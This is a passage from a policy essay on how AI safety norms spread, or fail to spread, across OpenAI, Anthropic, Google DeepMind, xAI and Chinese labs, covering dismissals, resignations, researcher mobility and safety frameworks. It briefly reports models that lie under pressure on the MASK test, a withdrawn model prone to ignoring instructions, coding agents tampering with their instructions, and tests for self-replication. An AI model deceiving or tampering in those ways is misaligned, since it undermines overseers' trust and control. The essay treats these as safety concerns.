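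The case suggests where the limit lies, because OpenAI let staff state frightening opinions in public but dismissed people over information that allegedly reached an outside evaluator. The information matters more for safety norms, since an outsider who hears only that an employee is worried doesn't learn which tests the lab ran, and so can't criticise it for skipping one.

This fits Belfield's view that confidentiality agreements are a major weakness in researchers' position, and the problem is old. In 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers for alleged leaking, one of them from a safety team (Woo and Palazzolo, *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). That year, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed a letter saying that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google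 DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*).

The dismissals also show that scarcity doesn't protect every researcher from being fired. OpenAI was prepared to lose three people with rare skills, perhaps because it thought tolerating a breach would do more harm than losing them, or because their departure would not delay a model.

### Protest resignations

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the leading labs were gambling with people's lives. His post had more than 115 million views within two days. In an interview for Mills's *Scoop* (2026), he said he had worked there for four months and left two months before any of his equity would have vested.

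Giving up that money makes the warning more credible, because people are less likely to sacrifice money for an opinion they don't hold. Coxon still owns equity in OpenAI, his previous employer and Anthropic's direct competitor, but his warning also covered OpenAI.

The resignation prompted people who had stayed to speak up. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. A senior employee who says this publicly and keeps his job makes it safer for others to agree.

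It is less clear what Coxon wanted Anthropic to do. Curi describes him as having "blasted" its safety practices, but Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that pressure to race would lead it to do so later. It is easier for a company to express sympathy with a fear about the future and then ignore it than to do the same with a complaint about a particular skipped test.

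Two other researchers have left in different circumstances. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for the evaluator METR, and Joshua Engels signed "Pacing the Frontier" as a Google research scientist and later resigned. Three departures are too few to disrupt companies with thousands of staff, so their effect depends on whether they persuade others.

In September OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which it judged unreliable and prone to ignoring instructions. This was the clearest example of restraint that autumn, and it came from the lab's ordinary procedures. Nothing public suggests that staff had threatened to quit over the model. Testers may have affected the launch more by reporting their results than they could have by resigning.

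Resignations can also weaken the position of the researchers who stay. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, 30 of whom insist on a test, and its managers agree to run the test only if at least 25% of researchers insist. If seven of the 30 resign in protest, 23 of the remaining 93 still insist, or 24.7%, and the managers can drop the test unless the resignations lead at least one more colleague to insist on it.

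### Where should safety-minded researchers work?

Researchers who want safer AI disagree about where they can do the most good. Andreas Kirsch, who signed the July statement as a senior research scientist at Google, favours gathering in the lab with the best governance. Others think researchers should stay where they are so that every lab has some safety-minded people. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and writers for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, favour leaving the labs for outside bodies.

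The first argument for gathering at a well-governed lab is that advice is useless if nobody has to follow it. Safety staff there may have the authority to delay a launch, and enough colleagues who share their norms to support them when they use it. If that lab stays at the frontier, it also shows rivals and legislators that careful testing is commercially possible. Gathering also takes talented people away from less careful labs, which could slow those labs down.

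A lab's own precautions can't prevent an accident at a less careful lab. Suppose the best-governed of five labs has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other four have a 10% chance each. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 35.7%. Making the best-governed lab perfectly safe would reduce that to 34.4%. Cutting the risk at one of the other labs from 10% to 8% would reduce it slightly more.

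The case for researchers gathering at the best lab therefore depends on other labs copying it, or on governments forcing them to. Safety frameworks did spread between labs, which is encouraging, but their governance provisions spread much less, and in 2026 Anthropic itself dropped its promise to pause even if other labs did not. Researchers who join a lab because of its governance are also relying on that governance to last.

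The calculation above is the best argument for spreading researchers across labs, if they can reduce the risk at a careless one. An insider can see which tests the company skipped, suggest better ones, and warn managers before they make a decision that would be embarrassing to reverse. OpenAI's staff could hardly have influenced its Pentagon contract or its lobbying if the most worried employees had already left.

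Google's staff had less success. A researcher whom managers ignore may do harm by staying, because their presence can reassure outsiders that someone responsible is in charge, and their work may help the lab release models faster. They may also drift towards their employer's view, as the studies of academic patenting would predict. Someone who stays to influence a lab should probably decide in advance what would make them leave, and tell a friend outside the company.

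Outside bodies can avoid several of these problems. An independent evaluator can test models from several labs and has no equity that gains value as their sales grow. A regulator can require all the labs to meet the same standard, which removes much of the disadvantage a lab faces when it alone is careful. Both need people who know how frontier labs work, and there are few places to find them outside the labs.

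Researchers who leave a lab soon have outdated knowledge, and as outsiders they see only what companies or the law allow. Evaluators who depend on a lab for access also have a reason not to offend it. The OpenAI dismissals would further limit what outsiders learn if staff become afraid to talk to evaluators even through approved channels.

Whether a researcher should stay or leave probably depends on their job. Someone whose departure would set back the next model loses that bargaining power by leaving, so they should usually use it before they resign. Someone who designs safety tests may have little bargaining power at one lab but could improve testing at several by moving to an evaluator or a government institute, as long as the labs give it real access. But if every good test designer left, the labs would have nobody on staff who could tell whether outside criticism was right.

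## Do safety norms reach labs outside the main American network?

Safety practices have reached Chinese AI companies and Elon Musk's xAI mostly through governments, published documents and public criticism. They have no close ties to the safety staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Few researchers move between Chinese and American labs, and politics is making contact harder. xAI recruits from the same pool as its American rivals but has few links to the safety research community.

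### Are American and Chinese researchers drifting apart?

Americans and Chinese write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, according to an analysis cited in The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). But the two countries also produce the most AI research, so one would expect them to collaborate often. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, compared the number of joint papers with the number there would be if each country kept its total amount of international work but chose partners at random. American and Chinese researchers wrote fewer papers together than this predicts and also cited each other less. Both gaps widened between 2000 and 2021, even as the number of joint papers grew.

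Conference papers show a similar gap. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, studied 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences. Between 2020 and 2024, the United States accounted for 34.6% of participation in international collaboration and China for 29.8%. If all countries' shares add up to 100%, random pairing would make at least 2 × 0.346 × 0.298, or about 21%, of collaborations US–Chinese. The actual share was about 12.4%.

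In machine learning it was only about 8%, less than the American share with Britain or Germany. Machine learning is probably the subfield that matters most to frontier labs, but its data look incomplete. Google appears in 348 machine learning collaborations and 950 in computer vision, which is odd for a company prominent in both. Missing affiliations might explain part of the sharp fall the study found in international machine learning work, though they would affect the 8% figure less.

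The decline in joint work seems to be recent. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million publications and described 2017–2021 as the peak of international collaboration, followed by "strategic bifurcation" from 2022. Zhang told The Wire China that US–Chinese partnership in AI peaked in 2019.

Conferences used to bring the two communities together, but that is getting harder too. On 23 March 2026, NeurIPS published rules that appeared to ban dozens of Chinese organisations under American sanctions. It reversed the decision four days later and apologised, blaming a misunderstanding with its lawyers. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that the China Association for Science and Technology still refused to count NeurIPS 2026 papers as achievements when assessing scientists. Some Chinese researchers decided not to submit because they feared for their careers.

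NeurIPS can only influence people who want to publish there. If it asked authors to report safety tests, a Chinese researcher whose employer gave no credit for NeurIPS papers would have little reason to comply. Researchers who do submit may still miss useful conversations at the conference. Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a Chinese report on another large AI conference, found that Chinese authors submitted the most papers but visa problems kept many of them away.

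### Where Chinese researchers train and work

A growing share of leading Chinese researchers never work abroad. The Economist traced the careers of almost 4,000 authors from a random sample of 600 papers at NeurIPS 2025. Of those with a Chinese first degree, 68% had stayed in China, compared with about a third in 2019. Overall, 37% of the authors worked for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. Secretive American labs publish less, so the sample probably understates how many leading researchers work in the United States.

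Most Chinese-origin AI researchers who had already settled in America have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed 100 who had papers at NeurIPS 2019 and worked at American institutions. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had moved to Chinese ones. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

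These careers leave some personal connections between the two countries. About 15% of the 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5, or roughly 72, had a degree from a Chinese institution, according to The Economist. Some of them must have former classmates at Chinese labs. But they can't freely discuss unreleased models, and contact with China can attract suspicion. An American computer science professor told The Wire China that everyone tends to overreact "to be on the safe side".

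People who return home can affect more than their own team. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, describes a study of elite Chinese scientists. Each additional returnee at a typical institution was associated with a 17% gain in citation-based research quality among local scientists who had never worked with a returnee. Better institutions may attract more returnees, so returnees may not account for the whole gain. The study also measured research quality rather than safety norms, and a returnee might teach colleagues a useful method without persuading their employer to delay a product.

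### The team behind DeepSeek

DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American rivals in January 2025, is a good example of a lab whose team mostly trained in China. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) examined the researchers who wrote the company's first five papers, using data from February 2025. Of the 201 with known affiliations, 111 (55%) had only been at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had at some point been at an American institution, 31 of them for one year.

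DeepSeek's team has grown since, but the proportion who have spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions has barely changed. *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (Johnston and Zegart, 2026) covered 356 authors across seven papers and found that this was true of 145 of the 271 with known affiliations, or 53.5%.

Both studies probably overstate DeepSeek's foreign ties. They use OpenAlex, a publication database that can merge the records of people who share a name. Such a merger can add a foreign affiliation but never remove one. The 2025 study listed DeepSeek authors at Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka, and credited the average author with 61 publications. The Economist also found that none of R1's core contributors had a degree from outside China.

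Even the DeepSeek researchers who really did spend time in America may have done little to spread safety norms. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, so a student who spent 2018 at an American university would have left before any existed. People who worked at a frontier lab more recently would be much better able to spread these practices, but a study of university affiliations can't show how many of them DeepSeek has hired.

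### Travel limits

The Chinese government is now restricting travel by some of the people most useful for such contact. In March 2025, it reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States. By May 2026, people on important projects at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official permission to go abroad, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. In September, the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission.

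Broader rules that took effect on 15 September let the authorities stop citizens from leaving China if those citizens endanger "industrial or technological security", a phrase that officials can interpret widely (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)). A researcher who wants to describe an unpublished safety problem to a foreign colleague would have to consider whether doing so counts as a leak.

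Papers and model weights still move between the US and China, but an analyst at the Singapore institute RSIS writes in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) that "the tacit layer" stops moving. For safety, this unwritten knowledge includes how hard to push a model during a test, which worrying results turned out to be mistakes, and whether researchers at another lab take their own published promises seriously.

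### What have Chinese labs adopted?

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed AI safety commitments. They promised to create safety teams, test their models with simulated attacks, protect data and disclose more about risks. An industry alliance with close government ties organised the commitments seven months after the Seoul summit. The commitments share much of their content with the Seoul pledge but include less about when a company should stop developing a model.

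Shanghai AI Laboratory, a publicly funded research institute, went further in July 2025, when it published a framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risks. Under its rules, developers should stop developing or releasing a model that crosses a red line until the risk is under control. The laboratory then tested recent models for risks including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. No model crossed a red line, but some crossed yellow lines.

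China's national cybersecurity standards committee published an AI safety governance framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. Both cover misuse for weapons and possible loss of control of AI, with more emphasis on loss of control in the second. The framework is guidance for officials and companies across the economy, so it is much broader than a lab's own safety policy and doesn't specify when a particular company would hold back a model.

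Individual labs have published much less. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had signed the December commitments, but by June 2026 none of them had its own safety framework or had described testing its flagship model for biological or chemical risks.

Chinese labs do test their models before release. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to meet government security requirements. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. The forbidden questions cover topics such as political subversion, discrimination and violence. A Chinese lab can therefore have an experienced testing team that has never checked whether its model would help a skilled attacker make a virus more dangerous.

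DeepSeek disclosed more about R1 after reviewers of its *Nature* paper asked for more information about the model, including its safety. The paper appeared in September 2025 with a detailed safety evaluation, in which the company rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, comparable to an older version of GPT-4o. The journal could get DeepSeek to publish these results, but it had no power over the model's release, which had happened eight months earlier.

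### Contact, government or independent invention?

Developers in China and America may have adopted similar rules because they faced the same problem. Anyone who runs a public chatbot will soon want it to refuse some requests, and will then need to measure how often it does. Convincing evidence of copying would be a distinctive detail that two developers are unlikely to invent separately. Researchers have used long LaTeX macros in this way to trace how habits pass from one coauthor to another.

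The Shanghai framework comes closest. Like the American frameworks, it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and actions to take when a model crosses them. The idea could plausibly have spread through personal contacts. Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, had been affiliated with an AI governance centre at Oxford, and in March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on red lines for AI that included self-replication and help with weapons. But the framework also draws on the laboratory's own theory that capability and safety should advance together. Local scientists appear to have adapted a foreign idea that reached them through a small group of people.

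The brokers seem to have reached an institute more easily than companies. Shanghai AI Laboratory doesn't depend on selling its models, so it has less to lose by adopting a threshold than Alibaba or Z.ai. If those companies adopted the framework and then delayed a release because of it, that would be much better evidence that contact between scientists had spread a norm.

The December commitments more likely came through government than through contact with American researchers. Zhipu had signed the Seoul pledge itself, and any official could read the pledge online. The rules on forbidden questions come from Chinese censorship and information security, which are much older than the American safety frameworks.

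News also reaches China quickly. A Google DeepMind researcher announced his resignation on 13 September 2026. The next day, Liu Xiaojie (2026) reported in the Chinese business outlet Yicai on the researcher's fear of losing control of AI and on similar warnings from two former Anthropic researchers. Chinese labs almost certainly know about these concerns. A lack of contact therefore doesn't explain much about the first stage, whether a lab hears of a practice, but it could matter more for whether the lab carries it out well.

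The limited testing may also have causes other than weak contact. Chinese labs have less money and computing power than the leading American ones, and may see less need to test a model for dangers that more capable American models have already revealed. Mistral, a French company whose staff face none of China's travel limits, also had no published framework in June 2026. This suggests that a lab's size and distance from the frontier matter as well as its nationality.

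### xAI: hiring researchers without adopting the norms

Musk founded xAI in 2023 with a group that included former researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI and Google, so it had plenty of people who knew how frontier labs worked. But most of them had built models rather than tested them for danger, and they joined a new company with no established safety team to set expectations. The case fits the pattern that researchers who change labs bring technical knowledge with them more easily than safety norms.

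A promise to governments led xAI to write a safety framework, but the company was slow to finish it. xAI signed the Seoul pledge in May 2024 and published a draft framework in February 2025. It said it would finish within three months but took six. In July 2025, it also released Grok 4 without publishing a report on the model's safety tests.

Boaz Barak of OpenAI publicly called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic publicly called the missing documentation reckless. Six weeks after the launch, xAI published a report on Grok 4, along with its finished framework. It might have done so anyway, since it had already promised both. Still, this is one of the clearest cases of researchers penalising another lab for breaking a safety norm, and they didn't need any influence inside the company to do it.

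The framework's requirements were weak. One condition for release was that a model lie less than half the time on MASK, which tests whether models under pressure state things they don't believe. Grok 4 passed after lying in 43% of cases, and a version of Grok 4.1 passed that November with 49%. Outside criticism evidently didn't persuade xAI to set a strict threshold, though it did get the company to publish one.

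Hardly anyone from xAI signed the July 2026 petition on pacing AI development. In the SaferAI study, xAI's safety framework scored below those of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. The four labs rank in the same order by framework score as by the share of staff who signed. The two rankings would match by chance one time in 24, but four labs are too few to show whether safety-minded staff produce better frameworks or better frameworks attract safety-minded staff.

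Other comparisons weaken the case that staff ties spread safety norms. G42 in Abu Dhabi, which had help from an outside nonprofit, scored higher than DeepMind. xAI also shares some of its gaps with other companies. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta all a zero on whether they have a dedicated executive for risk.

Ownership could explain xAI's record at least as well. Musk controls the company, which became part of SpaceX in February 2026, so staff who want a test have few powerful people to persuade besides him. He knows the safety arguments, but his endorsement of them has not made xAI a leader in testing. He signed a letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause on training the largest models, and Liu reports that in September 2026 he publicly agreed with Dario Amodei about controlling the pace of AI.

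xAI's strategy may matter too. The company started developing models years after OpenAI and DeepMind, which gave it a reason to release them quickly, and it advertised Grok as less restrictive than rival chatbots. Customers who chose Grok for that reason are unlikely to leave over a missing safety report. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public assessments especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. If the engineers xAI wants to hire care mainly about computing power and pay, criticism from safety researchers does it little harm.

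If xAI hired a sizeable group of experienced safety staff while Musk stayed in charge, the outcome could separate these explanations. If its tests then improved, ties would look more important than they do now. If the newcomers left within a year and nothing changed, ownership would be the better explanation.

### When do outsiders undermine a norm?

A norm that protects against a lab's own accidents can work even if outsiders ignore it. When Anthropic checks whether its coding agents are tampering with their instructions, it reduces the chance that those agents will cause damage, whatever DeepSeek does. Guarding the weights of its best model likewise makes them harder to steal even if every other lab is careless, though thieves may turn to a lab with weaker security.

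A norm against giving the public a dangerous capability is more fragile, because users can get the capability from a lab that doesn't follow the norm. If every American lab restricted a new hacking ability and Z.ai did not, the restriction might delay wide access by only six or seven months, the estimated lag of Z.ai's best open-weight model in October 2026. That may be enough time to fix a lot of vulnerable software, but it would do much less to help hospitals prepare for an engineered virus.

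Labs outside the core can also weaken its norms without persuading anyone that the norms are wrong. Several labs' frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, and Stelling and colleagues think this could lead the labs to lower their standards together. A careless release by xAI or DeepSeek could then give a more careful lab grounds to relax its safeguards.

Safety commitments that depend on every lab are especially vulnerable to labs that safety norms don't reach. Anthropic, for example, has committed to match its competitors' efforts if all those with sufficiently advanced models can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Suppose four well-connected labs each have an independent 90% chance of showing this. The chance that all four succeed is about 66%. Adding a fifth lab, outside their network, with a 20% chance lowers the chance that all succeed to about 13%.

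Labs may even relax their safety norms because of how they expect outsiders to behave. According to Liu, Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that people there "believe others will not act responsibly" and so feel they must build the technology themselves. Some Chinese executives may well think the same about American labs. Close contact or credible outside tests could correct this belief where it is mistaken, but travel limits and boycotts leave each side to judge the other mainly by what it publishes.

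A lab can limit this effect by writing its exceptions narrowly. OpenAI, for example, may relax its safeguards only after confirming that a rival has released a dangerous model, so a rumour of a release is not enough. A reckless outsider can still lower the standard somewhat under such a clause.
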